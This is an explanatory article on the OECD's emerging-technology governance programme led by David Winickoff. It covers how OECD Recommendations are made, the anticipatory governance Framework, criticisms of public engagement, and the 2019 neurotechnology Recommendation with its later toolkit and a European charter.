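# David Winickoff and the OECD's technology governance programme

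## The OECD unit and its non-binding standards

David Winickoff is a lawyer who leads work on emerging technologies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries based in Paris. He and a small group of colleagues write policy analysis and draft non-binding international standards for fields such as neurotechnology (devices and procedures that monitor or alter the brain and nervous system) and synthetic biology (the design and modification of living systems). The programme is best known for a 2019 Recommendation on neurotechnology and the April 2024 OECD Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies, on how governments can act on a technology early without claiming to predict how it will develop.

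Technology governance is the exercise of political, economic and administrative authority over how people develop, spread and use technology. Regulation is only part of it. In *An Anticipatory Framework for the Governance of Emerging Technology*, slides for a March 2023 talk, Winickoff (2023) listed research funders, university patent offices, investors and patient groups alongside legislators and regulators as parts of a possible governance system. Many of these bodies work through soft law, meaning principles, standards and codes that guide conduct without legal force. A company can write soft law for itself, as Google did with its AI principles. The OECD's version is more formal because governments negotiate the text and then commit to it.

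### Who decides

The OECD's highest body is its Council. The OECD describes it as a group of ambassadors who decide by consensus, so every member country must at least accept a text for it to pass. According to the OECD's *Organisational structure*, more than 300 committees and other specialist groups sit below the Council. A secretariat of more than 3,500 staff serves them all.

One of the committees is the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP), which dates from 1972 and consists of government delegates. It oversees several narrower groups, which the OECD listed in its briefing for the committee's 2024 ministerial meeting, including the Working Party on Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Converging Technologies (BNCT). "Converging technologies" are technologies from different fields that people combine, such as AI and neuroscience. Winickoff is the BNCT's secretary, so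 he works for its delegates and is not one of them.

Secretariat staff organise the workshops and write the drafts. BNCT delegates steer the work and comment on the drafts. The CSTP decides whether to propose a Recommendation to the Council, and only the Council can adopt one.

Delegates sometimes exercise little control over what the secretariat writes. In December 2021 the OECD held a conference on how to steer new technologies towards social goals. The secretariat wrote up the proceedings, with Winickoff as the contact, and presented them to the BNCT in May 2022. No delegate commented, and the OECD published *Technology in and for society* in February 2023. This was only a report on a meeting, and delegates presumably read a draft Recommendation more closely. But the document presented in May also listed possible directions for the working party's future work and included a question to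 delegates about how to use the conference's ideas in their plans for 2023–24. Staff therefore have a good deal of influence over the options delegates choose from.

Governments can also influence the OECD's work by funding it. The United Kingdom made a voluntary contribution to a 2026 paper on emerging biotechnologies by Pierre Sarliève and Laura Victoria García of the OECD's science directorate. The paper informs a new BNCT Recommendation on the same subject, which Sarliève and García expected by the end of 2026.

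### Winickoff and his colleagues

Winickoff holds degrees from Yale, Cambridge and Harvard Law School. Before joining the OECD he was a tenured professor of bioethics and biotechnology policy at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directed the science and technology studies programme for four years, according to the Council of Europe's speaker biography, *David Winickoff*. At Berkeley he studied how rules and rights come into being in areas such as food safety, patents and research on human subjects, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's profile, *David Winickoff*, and at the OECD he began taking part in that process.

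Science and technology studies examines how science, technology and society shape one another, and the field's main argument helps explain much of the programme's vocabulary. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar in the field at Harvard, set out that argument in her keynote at the 2021 conference. After the Second World War, she said, governments and scientists worked under a kind of social contract in which the state paid for research, scientists set their own agendas, and everyone assumed that more science would bring more innovation. This view rested on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

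Scholars in the field reject that belief. They argue that people decide which research to fund, what to design for and whose expertise counts, and could decide otherwise. If so, these choices are political, and citizens have a claim to take part in them before the product exists. In its report on the conference, the OECD argued for wider participation on grounds of democratic legitimacy and better science and technology. The second claim is empirical and could be false, but the argument from legitimacy does not depend on it.

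Winickoff's profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *David Winickoff*, lists him as Head of the Responsible Innovation Unit, within the Science and Technology Policy Division, while Sarliève and García credited him in 2026 as Senior Policy Analyst. The two titles are probably compatible, because a speaker page on the OECD's events site, also called *David Winickoff*, gives both. Most likely, "Senior Policy Analyst" is his staff grade and "Head of Unit" his function. The AI site profile is undated, so the 2026 credit is the safer guide to his formal title, but it does not show whether the unit still has the same name.

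Alessandra Colecchia heads the division, and she and Winickoff oversaw the 2026 biotechnology paper. Laura Kreiling, a management scientist who once ran projects in the car industry, works on putting the neurotechnology Recommendation into practice, according to her biography at the Collège de France. Sarliève and García thanked her for comments on their paper but did not give her role.

Douglas Robinson moved from physics and space science to a doctorate in anticipatory governance, and then to the OECD, according to the Fundación Bankinter's profile *Douglas Robinson*. He specialises in strategic intelligence, the OECD's term for usable knowledge about where a technology may go and what it may do. *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance* (Robinson and Doherty, 2025), which he co-wrote for the OECD, is a primer on the subject for policymakers.

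Hermann Garden, whose background is in medicines development, was Winickoff's main co-author on neurotechnology. They wrote a 2018 paper on its governance and then a book chapter, Winickoff and Garden (2021), *The OECD Approach to Responsible Innovation*. A speaker listing for a science summit at the 2022 United Nations General Assembly, *Dr. Hermann Garden* on Sched, lists him as an OECD policy adviser, but it is unclear whether he still works there.

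### What a Recommendation commits a government to

Treaties negotiated at the OECD, such as the Anti-Bribery Convention, bind the countries that become party to them, and a Decision of the Council binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, and a government that accepts one but does nothing faces no court or penalty. The OECD defines a Recommendation as a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" its principles. Adherents are the countries, OECD members or not, that have accepted the text.

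An ordinary policy paper carries no such commitment. When the CSTP and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved *An Overview of National Strategies and Policies for Quantum Technologies* (2025) by written procedure, they agreed to its release but did not promise to carry anything out. The 2024 Framework has more political standing because it was one of the foundations for a declaration by science ministers, but it is not a Recommendation either.

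The OECD (2025) counted 270 legal instruments in force, the vast majority of them non-binding. It claimed a high level of implementation, which it attributed to evidence, consensus and structured follow-up. The OECD was assessing its own output, but its explanation is plausible enough, because a government that helped to negotiate a text, and could have blocked it, will find it awkward to disown later.

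Peer review, in which governments examine one another's policies, adds some pressure. The OECD's *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) presents it as the organisation's trademark tool, but its role in Winickoff's programme is more limited. The neurotechnology Recommendation provides for a forum where governments can exchange experience and for periodic reports to the Council, but it contains no schedule of country-by-country reviews. Winickoff's 2023 slides likewise emphasise peer learning and the exchange of good practice, which are gentler than inspection.

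Non-binding standards carry more weight during accession, when OECD committees evaluate the applicant country against every legal instrument in force, binding or not. Winickoff put this strongly, saying that new members "must demonstrate compliance". A candidate therefore has a reason to take even a minor Recommendation seriously, while existing members face no comparable test.

During the accession rounds that began in 2007, committees went through the whole stock of instruments with each candidate and found that some no longer served any purpose. Later checks found texts that nobody had followed up since their adoption, or since a single report a few years afterwards. In July 2017 the Council repealed 32 outdated instruments, 12% of the total. The OECD also acknowledged that committees tend to favour new work over maintaining old standards. Since January 2019 new Recommendations have carried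 a clause that requires a report to the Council within five years and at least every ten years after that. The clause ensures that each text is looked at again, though governments may not have acted on it in the meantime.

### From workshop to Council

In principle, the OECD develops standards at its members' request, according to its brochure *Raising the bar*. The neurotechnology text took five years to develop. The BNCT opened a project in 2015, and a steering group of its delegates and appointed experts oversaw a series of workshops with researchers, companies, health professionals and civil society. One took place in Washington in September 2017, and Garden and Winickoff (2018) summarised the discussion in *Issues in neurotechnology governance*. The steering group also guided the drafting, which turned participants' concerns into a set of principles and then into a legal text.

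The CSTP then proposed the draft to the Council, which adopted it on 11 December 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) is based on Article 5(b) of the organisation's founding convention, which provides for non-binding acts. In the same text, the Council told the CSTP to monitor implementation through the BNCT and invited it to write practical guidance. The working party that shaped the standard therefore also reports on whether it works, which brings expertise but also creates an obvious conflict of interest.

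The long consultation collects opinions, but Winickoff also argued in his slides that an inclusive process makes a standard more likely to be taken up. The idea is that people who helped write a text will go home and use it. Still, five years is a long time to spend on this in a field that moves quickly.

The OECD moved faster on AI, producing its AI Principles in a year. These are far better known than anything from the BNCT, and they came from a different part of the organisation. In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, now the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and the Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. That June the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, welcomed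 a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation.

The Digital Policy Committee has remained responsible for the AI Principles. It set up its own Working Party on AI Governance in 2022, and the Council revised the Recommendation in 2023 and again in 2024, the second time based on the committee's five-year report. Winickoff's programme was not responsible for any of this work. Its role is easy to misread because he cites the AI and neurotechnology Recommendations side by side as examples of OECD soft law, and the preamble of the neurotechnology text refers to the AI one.

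### The Global Forum on Technology

The two sides of the organisation meet in the Global Forum on Technology, where governments, companies, trade unions, academics and civil society hold discussions but adopt no standards. After a ministerial conference on the digital economy in Gran Canaria in December 2022, the Spanish government's press service reported that Spain had joined the United States and the United Kingdom in launching the Forum (La Moncloa, 2022). The OECD said the Forum would "foresee and get ahead of long-term opportunities and risks" and fill gaps between existing bodies.

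Winickoff co-leads the Forum on behalf of the Science and Technology Policy Division. The Forum's first event, on 6 June 2023, drew more than 300 participants from over 50 countries, by the OECD's count. The organisers picked three technologies to begin with: synthetic biology, quantum technologies and immersive technologies such as virtual reality. Synthetic biology is closest to the BNCT's work. Robinson led the Forum's expert group on it, which had 66 members from 29 countries, according to the speaker notes for *Building our Biofuture*, an OECD event on new biotechnologies.

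Quantum technology has since gone furthest towards a formal standard. By June 2025 the Digital Policy Committee and the CSTP had begun joint work on a Recommendation, and a year later the OECD (2026) announced that ministers had welcomed the finished text at the annual Council meeting. At the same meeting, the Forum held a side event on quantum co-operation with support from Finland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom (OECD, *International co-operation for the second quantum revolution*, 2026). It is hard to tell from the outside how much the Forum's discussions contributed to the Recommendation, because the two committees had their own reasons to want one.

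## How the OECD proposes to govern technology early

Governments can steer a new technology most easily and cheaply early in its development, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users have invested heavily, and any change is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A government that acts early can also close off a useful line of development before anyone has explored it.

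Winickoff and Sebastian Pfotenhauer, who studies innovation at the Technical University of Munich, addressed the dilemma in a 2018 chapter for the OECD. They argued that the usual regulatory tools, which are risk assessment, product standards, export controls and liability law, deal mostly with measurable harms or come into play too late, after designers have made the important choices. For example, a regulator can check that a brain implant is safe and effective without considering how it might affect mental privacy in the long run.

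Winickoff and Pfotenhauer proposed upstream governance, which means shaping a technology during research, funding and design, before products reach the market. Governments would still regulate products, but they would also influence who takes part in developing a technology, when, and towards what end. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer wanted this process to anticipate problems, include the public and aim at social goals.

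David Guston of Arizona State University, who contributed a short text to the chapter, described anticipation as asking about plausible futures so that people can act now to bring about the ones they want. Having more people ask such questions earlier is meant to help them notice problems while they are still easy to fix.

### Three places to intervene

In participatory agenda-setting, a government or research funder asks citizens what research should be for before the research begins, and turns their answers into a list of topics. The Dutch government began doing this in 2014 for its National Research Agenda. Anyone living in the Netherlands could submit a question for scientists on a website. The organisers sorted the questions into 248 groups, 900 people discussed them at three conferences, and an expert panel cut the list to 140. The organisers then linked the 140 questions to the priorities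 of the national research organisations.

The public can lose its influence at any of these steps. Experts made the final selection, and if the organisers mostly fitted the surviving questions to existing priorities, the agenda might have looked much the same without the exercise. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer reported that, by the time the agenda came out, more than half of the people who submitted a question had been invited to a lecture, public meeting or online forum. That figure measures outreach, not whether any research funding was redirected.

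Co-creation comes later, while people are building and testing the technology. Developers work with public bodies and future users, often in a test bed, a real place to experiment before a wider launch. The designers of a robot for nursing homes might work with patients, relatives, nurses and insurers. This collaboration should improve the product, and the authorities should learn which rules need to change.

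One of the chapter's examples is the Toronto waterfront. In 2017 Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a partnership there between Waterfront Toronto, a public development body, and Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The plans included self-driving shuttles, modular housing and delivery robots, and the city was prepared to waive many of its rules on buildings, transport and energy.

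Critics later argued that such test sites create physical commitments that favour particular actors, often companies. Pfotenhauer (2023) recounted this criticism in *From "More Innovation" to "Better Innovation"?* and called Sidewalk Labs a notorious example. Once a company's infrastructure is in the ground, a city may struggle to remove it, whatever the trial's results, so the test bed can create the lock-in that early governance is meant to prevent.

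Values-based design means building chosen social values into a technology or technical standard at the design stage. Engineers, companies and standards bodies do most of this design. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer pointed out that standards carry values even when nobody intends it. Aircraft seats, for instance, follow standard body measurements, which disadvantages people who don't match them. A standard is hard to replace once it has spread.

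Their example of doing this deliberately is "Safety by Design" in nanotechnology, where developers collect information on a material's harmful effects from the earliest research and try to engineer those effects out. This works best for hazards that developers can test for in a laboratory, and helps much less with the social effects that make the Collingridge dilemma hard, which appear only after millions of people have adopted a product.

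Standards bodies have weaknesses too. They can be slow and rigid, and some listen to a much wider range of people than others. A single country can dominate the process to press a technological advantage. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer also warned of capture by narrow interests.

### The 2023 chapter

Five years later the OECD rearranged these ideas into three layers in *Emerging technology governance* (2023), a chapter of its *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook*. The first layer is values, which define what is worth protecting. The second is design criteria for good governance, which should be anticipatory, inclusive, adaptive and international. The third is tools for meeting those criteria, and the chapter covers technology assessment, public engagement and soft law.

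The OECD described how to build values into technology once people had agreed on them. It declined to say which values those should be or how to reconcile competing ones. Governments with different priorities can therefore use the scheme, but it gives them little help when, say, privacy and security conflict.

Technology assessment is a structured study of a technology's likely social, economic, environmental and legal consequences. The United States Congress set up an office for it about 50 years before the chapter appeared, and European parliaments followed. Experts did most of the early work, while newer, participatory versions involve citizens and affected groups. The OECD acknowledged critics' complaints that participatory assessment has little effect on decisions.

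The chapter sorts public engagement by purpose. Some activities prepare people to take part, such as training scientists to communicate or journalists to understand science. Others, such as citizens' juries, gather opinions. The most demanding kind involves people directly in the work, for example when patient groups help set a research agenda or users help test a prototype.

The OECD's example of soft law was the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. They have no legal force, but universities, funders and journals can require scientists to follow them. The society revised the guidelines in 2021 to cover advances since 2016, such as new ways of culturing human embryos. Legislatures rarely move that fast. But a private society can skip the public comment periods and other procedures that lawmakers have to follow, so its rules may have less legitimacy.

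### The five elements of the 2024 Framework

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) turned the three layers into five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Most of the content was familiar by then, but some of it had moved:

| Idea | 2018 chapter | 2023 chapter | 2024 Framework |
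|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory agenda-setting | One of three instruments | A form of public engagement | Stakeholder engagement |
| Test beds | A form of co-creation | A form of public engagement | Agile regulation |
| Values-based design | One of three instruments | A form of soft law | Guiding values and agile regulation |
| Foresight and technology assessment | Background idea | Main tool for anticipation | Strategic intelligence |
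| International co-operation | Closing recommendation | Design criterion | An element of its own |

In 2018, test beds were a way for users and the public to shape a technology. The Framework gives them a different place and treats them mainly as a way for regulators to learn.

Science ministers "welcomed" the Framework in April 2024, according to the OECD's programme web page, *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*. The news service Science|Business reported that they had "endorsed" it, which sounds firmer. The Framework is not a legal instrument, although the OECD said it might inform future ones.

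The Framework is less neutral about guiding values than the 2023 chapter. The OECD advised governments to start from values that liberal democracies share, work out which others matter for the technology in question, and create forums where people can debate them. Funders, designers and regulators should each build the results into their own work. In *Realising the Transformative Potential of Technology*, a set of slides on the draft, Winickoff (2023) identified five stages at which to do this, from setting the direction of research to transferring the finished technology. Universities have a role in the last stage, since they can presumably attach conditions when they license an invention to a company.

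Strategic intelligence has the most detailed procedure. A government first scans the horizon for weak signals of important new technologies. It then quickly assesses each candidate to decide how worrying it is and whether it is time to act. Only the technologies that seem important get a full appraisal, which costs more and involves more people.

The OECD's summary of the Framework refers to six dimensions for the diagnosis without listing them. In the September 2023 draft, Winickoff gave them as:

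- uncertainty
- risk
- social licence, or roughly whether the public accepts the technology
- the pace at which the technology is emerging
- strategic importance
- gaps in governance

The OECD may have changed the list before publication. In the draft, the diagnosis also helps a government choose its next step. A government that doesn't know how fast a field is moving can commission forecasts, while technology assessment is the better choice for one that suspects gaps in existing rules. Winickoff was explicit that appraisal only informs the decision.

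According to SwissCore's summary in *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, the 2025 primer by Robinson and Doherty covers five methods of appraisal: horizon scanning, strategic foresight, technology assessment by experts, participatory technology assessment, and text mining, which uses software to find patterns in scientific papers and patents. All five are useful when a government is working out what it needs. Foresight and the two kinds of assessment help most in designing a policy, while horizon scanning and text mining add little at that stage. Once the policy is running, participatory assessment and text mining become especially useful.

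Of these methods, foresight addresses the Collingridge dilemma most directly. Practitioners map out several possible futures and look for a policy that would work in a wide range of them, so they don't need to know which one will happen. Horizon scanning is harder because someone has to tell important early signals from noise. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a working paper that draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists interpreting early signals among the main challenges.

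The OECD told governments to use the same six dimensions to decide how many stakeholders to involve and how deeply. It also told them to invest in engagement over the long term, let citizens help write technology strategies, and keep loud vested interests from taking over.

Engaging the public early is difficult in practice, and the OECD had described many of the problems in 2023. Innovators may treat engagement as a formality. Established decision-makers often have more to gain from an exercise, while marginalised communities may have more to lose. People also have little reason to spend an evening discussing a technology that doesn't yet exist in a form they can use. The OECD advised asking about goals or future products instead, as a British project did by running public trials of driverless vehicles. This helps, but the public still faces a version of the dilemma, because the earlier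 a government asks, the less people know about the technology.

Agile regulation means reviewing rules repeatedly as evidence comes in and co-ordinating agencies with overlapping responsibilities. Regulators can set the outcome they want and let companies decide how to reach it. They can also experiment with test beds, which are mostly for trying out the technology, or with regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities temporarily loosen or modify the rules to see what happens. The Framework recommends soft law as a complement to regulation. Winickoff's draft added that voluntary schemes need close monitoring and credible sanctions for misconduct.

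The actions under international co-operation are to hold early discussions, agree on what counts as evidence, work together on research and develop common standards. Competition is an obstacle. Science|Business quoted the Framework's warning that "deepening competition" between countries could put "downward pressure" on controls. China sent representatives to the 2024 meeting, though not at ministerial level, and did not endorse the Framework. Starting from the values of liberal democracies makes agreement easier within the OECD but probably makes it harder to bring in China. Controls are most exposed to the pressure of competition when only some of the competing countries accept them.

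How a government uses the five elements depends on how far a technology has developed. In a later restatement, the OECD contrasted quantum computing, whose risks and benefits are still somewhat speculative, with synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun. Where rules already exist or are being developed, as in biosafety and AI, the government's job may be to fill gaps and co-ordinate. This approach is sensible but leaves a great deal to judgement, so Science|Business had some reason to call the Framework "high-level and abstract".

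### Criticism of the approach

Guston conceded in the 2018 chapter that anticipatory governance does not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, but called it "the best hope of living within it". This more modest claim is easier to defend, but it still requires that one of the futures people imagine resembles what happens, and that there is something worth doing about it in advance. The OECD cited the release of generative AI, which surprised many people, as a reason for more anticipation. Governments had been practising technology assessment for decades by then, so the surprise is also a reason to expect less from anticipation.

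Winickoff and Pfotenhauer themselves also asked who gets to take part, whose interests prevail, whether expert users should count for more than ordinary citizens, and at what point engagement starts to get in the way of innovation. They replied that the answers depend heavily on context and that good models exist. This is reasonable, but an organiser who can choose the participants can often influence the result, and a government that wants a particular answer can easily claim that the context calls for it.

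The sharpest criticism came from Frahm, Doezema and Pfotenhauer in *Fixing Technology with Society* (2022), a study of responsible innovation at the OECD and the European Commission. Responsible innovation means trying to align research with society's values and needs while the work is under way. Pfotenhauer had contributed to the OECD programme he was criticising.

Officials used to blame public resistance to new technology on a knowledge deficit, believing that people objected because they didn't understand the science. Scholars of science and technology have criticised that idea for decades. Frahm and her colleagues built on this criticism, arguing that the two organisations had replaced the knowledge deficit with a democratic one, in which too little public engagement holds back the uptake of new technologies. In their account, responsible innovation then becomes the remedy, and the organisations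 that promote it gain authority over what democracy and innovation should look like. On this view, public engagement serves a market-liberal order in which the technology will spread anyway.

The programme's own texts lend this some support. In 2018 Winickoff and Pfotenhauer criticised the habit of treating the public as passive consumers whose acceptance has to be won, but they also recommended upstream methods to industry as a way to avoid a backlash. The 2023 chapter lists public acceptance and fewer failed product launches among the benefits of engagement. Winickoff's slides from that year give "public acceptance deficits" as one reason to govern technology. None of the key actions in the OECD's summary of the Framework provides for a decision to stop developing a technology.

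The best reply in these texts is that democratic legitimacy is a reason for engagement even when engagement slows things down or doesn't increase uptake. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer borrowed from the political theorist Langdon Winner the idea that technologies work like legislation, because they shape how people live and are hard to repeal. They also wrote that governments should explore public concerns and incorporate them rather than silence them. The OECD added in 2023 that consultation with a predetermined outcome can destroy trust, so engagement that is only for show may also fail to win people over.

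I think the critics are right about the mixture of motives, but mixed motives don't make engagement worthless.

Public engagement should be judged by whether the public can change the result. By 2023, Pfotenhauer was cautiously optimistic. He thought much of the interest in responsibility was fleeting and instrumental, but that it had given critical scholars a place in discussions that used to exclude them. He also regarded the OECD's 2019 neurotechnology Recommendation as a significant departure for an organisation that usually favours innovation unapologetically.

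Winickoff and Pfotenhauer pointed to the European Commission's research programme as an example of upstream governance entering policy. But by the mid-2010s, according to *Governing beyond the project*, a study of research funding, the Commission was giving less priority to public deliberation before research began. It put more emphasis on having citizens help carry out the research, a role that gives them much less say in how it is governed.

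## The 2019 neurotechnology recommendation and its follow-up

The OECD had medical and economic reasons for choosing neurotechnology, as well as ethical ones. Mental illness affected more than one in six Europeans and cost Europe over EUR 600 billion in 2015, according to *Responsible innovation in neurotechnology enterprises* (2019), a working paper for which Winickoff and Garden were the contacts. Around 50 million people worldwide had dementia, and no treatment could stop it. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Korea had started large brain research programmes, and companies were turning the results into products. Between 2008 and 2016, annual patent filings on health-related neurotechnology rose from 101 to 943 in China and fell from 1,067 to 851 in the United States.

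The ethical case for singling out neurotechnology was that the brain is closely tied to identity, agency and accountability. A device that records brain activity may reveal things its user would rather keep private, and one that stimulates the brain may change how the user thinks or feels. Companies were also starting to sell headsets directly to consumers, outside medical oversight.

Much of the basic research still depended on public money, so governments had some influence over it before products reached the market. The OECD's 2017 policy paper *Neurotechnology and society* therefore looked at how research funders could bring social concerns into the early development of the technology. Garden and Winickoff reported that participants at that year's Washington workshop thought international recommendations might help, as long as they covered laboratories, clinics and industry.

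The next workshop, in Shanghai on 6–7 September 2018, focused mainly on industry. More than 120 people from 12 countries attended, including company leaders, venture capitalists and insurers. China's National Center for Biotechnology Development hosted it with Tongji University's medical school, although China is not an OECD member. A Korean legal research institute and the Kavli Foundation, an American science charity, supported the workshop and the wider project.

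The working paper on the workshop backed the idea of international principles but warned against generalising across the field. It favoured regulation that starts from the technical features of each class of device over "broad and all-encompassing principles". Six weeks after the paper's release, the OECD Council adopted nine principles that make no distinction between electrodes implanted deep in the brain and removable headbands.

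### Definitions and scope

The OECD's definition of neurotechnology takes in any device or procedure for observing, studying, altering or imitating how human neural systems are built and how they work. This covers brain scanners, implants and consumer headsets, and the inclusion of imitation (the OECD's word is "emulate") seems to extend the definition to some computer simulations of the brain.

Personal brain data means data about the structure or functioning of an identifiable person's brain that includes unique information about their physiology, health or mental states. A recording of someone's brain waves would usually qualify. Heart rate or eye movements probably would not, even if a company used them to infer the same emotion it might infer from brain waves.

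Cognitive liberty, "the right to mental self-determination", appears only once in the principles, in a clause under which actors should "show due regard" for it. In November 2021 the OECD and the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, held a round table on whether neurotechnology calls for new human rights. The round table concluded that developing them might be premature, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the Rapporteurs Workshop on Human Rights and Neurotechnologies* (2026).

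The Council limited the Recommendation's purpose to responsible innovation in neurotechnology "for health", but the text defines health broadly, as complete physical, mental and social well-being. A headband sold to relieve stress could therefore be covered, but a games controller or a device that monitors employees' attention would be hard to include.

The gap has become more important as the number of consumer neurotechnology firms has grown. At a meeting in April 2026, Virginia Mahieu of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, presented an analysis of nearly 300 neurotechnology companies. About 60% were consumer firms, whose number had more than tripled in a decade, according to the European Brain Council (2026), a network of scientific societies, patient groups and companies.

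### The nine principles

Each principle comes with a list of things that "relevant actors should" do. These actors include companies, public bodies and individuals who take an active part in innovation, so the text is not only for governments. But it rarely specifies which actor is responsible for what.

Principles 1 to 3 cover the technology's purpose, its safety and access to it. Actors should "first and foremost" promote applications that benefit health. Under clause 1b, which adopts the idea of upstream governance, they should "take into account public values and concerns at the planning stage and design phase". They should also direct public support and economic incentives towards the greatest health needs, look for side effects early, keep monitoring products after launch and include under-represented groups in research.

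Under clause 1e, actors should prevent innovation that seeks to affect people's freedom and self-determination, particularly where it would worsen discrimination. This is one of the few places where the OECD recommends that something not be developed at all. However, the clause gives no test for distinguishing an unacceptable influence on the mind from a treatment that changes a patient's behaviour.

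Under Principle 4, on collaboration, scientists should work with social scientists, patients and users, and share data where appropriate. Principle 5 concerns public debate, and its clause 5c provides that the results of formal dialogues should be "considered and taken into account in decision-making wherever possible". This addresses the complaint that public engagement often has no effect on decisions, but a government can comply with the clause by considering the public's view and then rejecting it. The clause would have been stronger if it required the government to explain the rejection.

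Principle 6 is that oversight bodies should have the expertise to review research and scan for new developments. Clause 6e adds that actors should "develop institutional capacity and mechanisms of technology appraisal and/or foresight", which in practice means paying people to do this continuously. Principle 8 covers business conduct and trust. One of its more concrete clauses is that people should avoid hype and unfounded alarm in publicity, and disclose their interests.

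Under Principle 7, people should receive clear information about what happens to their brain data, give adequate consent, and have options to see, correct and delete the data. Policies should protect them from discrimination by employers, insurers and courts. Under Principle 9, actors should try to prevent harmful unintended uses "before neurotechnologies are deployed". Examples include intrusive surveillance, assessing people without their consent and manipulating their brain states.

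These aims can conflict. Open science works better when researchers pool data and keep it, but a person's right to delete their data is harder to uphold when many copies exist. The Council described the principles as complementary and wanted readers to consider them as a whole, but it gave no rule for choosing between them.

### Companies and investors

Many codes of ethics for technology place duties on scientists and doctors. Winickoff wanted funders, oversight bodies and companies to have duties too, because companies make many of the decisions about design, marketing and data. The Shanghai paper argues this at length. Start-ups do much of the innovating, so upstream governance has to include them.

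The paper also appeals to companies' self-interest. Customers have to trust a device that records their brain activity, and one irresponsible firm can damage the whole industry's reputation. Some companies had already appointed ethics advisory boards or written internal guidelines. Start-ups can't reach the market without investors, and the paper suggests guidance on "responsible investment". An investor could presumably ask about data protection before funding a company, when the founders have most reason to listen.

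The argument from reputation is weaker if one firm's misconduct harms the whole industry, because that firm bears only part of the damage and a start-up short of money may decide that the risk is worth taking. The paper acknowledged that start-ups lack staff and funds and face pressure to grow quickly, which discourages slow deliberation. Mahieu's findings suggest that self-interest hasn't been enough. Half of the companies her team analysed did not disclose in their terms and conditions that their products lacked medical certification, which could lead users to put off seeing a doctor.

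The Shanghai paper called for a mix of industry standards, ethical guidelines and clearer regulation, with different combinations for different uses, and did not treat voluntary action as a substitute for law. *The Global Governance of Neurotechnology*, a three-page commentary by Winickoff, Kreiling and Lennad (2024), argued for an "ecosystem approach". In guidance issued that month, the OECD likewise described private-sector governance as one part of an "ecosystem of approaches". This view is appealing because no single body has to foresee everything, but responsibility can become so widely shared that nobody notices when a task goes undone.

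### The toolkit

After 2019 the OECD held a series of events on implementing the Recommendation, starting with an online workshop hosted from Seoul in September 2020. It ran two workshops for the private sector, in 2022 and 2023, with BrainMind, a neurotechnology network. The OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), published in April, provided the written guidance that the Council had asked for. By then 39 countries had adhered to the Recommendation, including at least one non-member, since the OECD has 38 members.

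The toolkit rearranges the nine principles into 13 goals under the five elements of the anticipatory governance Framework. Five goals concern values: the public good, safety, access, data privacy and cognitive liberty. The other four elements have two goals each. Agile regulation, for instance, covers adapting the rules and encouraging responsible business. This arrangement is somewhat circular because, according to Kreiling in *The OECD's Work on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology*, the Recommendation had itself informed the Framework.

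Each goal has a page of possible actions, references to the relevant principles, and examples from different countries. The actions are more specific than the 2019 clauses. Under the safety goal, regulators could encourage developers to hire hackers to attack their devices, and to publish the results. Expert teams could audit a product before and after launch. The OECD also suggested consulting national security advisers and paying attention to export controls on components, neither of which the nine principles mention.

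The toolkit is better than the Recommendation at naming who might act, but its wording is weaker. Actors "should" follow the Recommendation's principles, while funders and policymakers "could" take the actions the toolkit suggests.

### From Principle 1 to the European charter

The toolkit's goal of "innovating for the public good" draws mainly on Principle 1. The OECD linked the goal to that principle's clauses on beneficial uses, health needs and avoiding harm, and to a Principle 2 clause on involving different groups in decisions about research priorities. It suggested that funders favour projects that serve human health and are developed through an inclusive process, and that national research strategies promote responsible innovation.

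One of the five examples under this goal is a charter that France's Ministry of Higher Education and Research adopted in 2022, after working on the text with companies, academics, patient associations and the national ethics committee. The charter includes measures to protect patients and consumers from harmful medical and non-medical uses. By March 2024 it had 34 signatories from the public and private sectors.

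The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies*, published in April 2025, describes the French charter as France's implementation of the OECD Recommendation. The toolkit does not attribute the French charter to the Recommendation. The French ethics committee contributed to both charters, so the European charter's description is probably well informed, but it does not establish whether France would have written something similar without the OECD.

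The OECD's influence on the European charter is easier to establish. The European Brain Council stated that it had adapted the charter's definitions from the OECD's, and several are identical. Some commitments also resemble OECD clauses. Signatories should avoid raising unrealistic hopes or unfounded fears, as under Principle 8. They should also "anticipate and block" activities that influence people's decisions by deliberately limiting their autonomy, which closely resembles a clause in Principle 9. The commitments to consider possible abuses at the design stage and to develop neurotechnology for health, especially mental health, correspond to Principle 1.

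The charter is also stricter and broader than its model. It covers non-medical products, and its definition of "neural data" includes signals from the peripheral nervous system and information that a device infers from heart rate or skin conductance. Signatories accept that someone must take responsibility for an implant throughout its working life, which matters to patients if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. They also agree to prevent the use of brain implants to enhance people without a qualifying medical condition, at least until Europe has full safety standards and a broad consensus.

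This is reasonable evidence that the Recommendation influenced the language of later texts, but evidence that it changed what companies do is much harder to find. The charter is voluntary, like the Recommendation, but the European Brain Council is piloting a "Seal of Trust" that would let an organisation verifiably show that it follows the principles.

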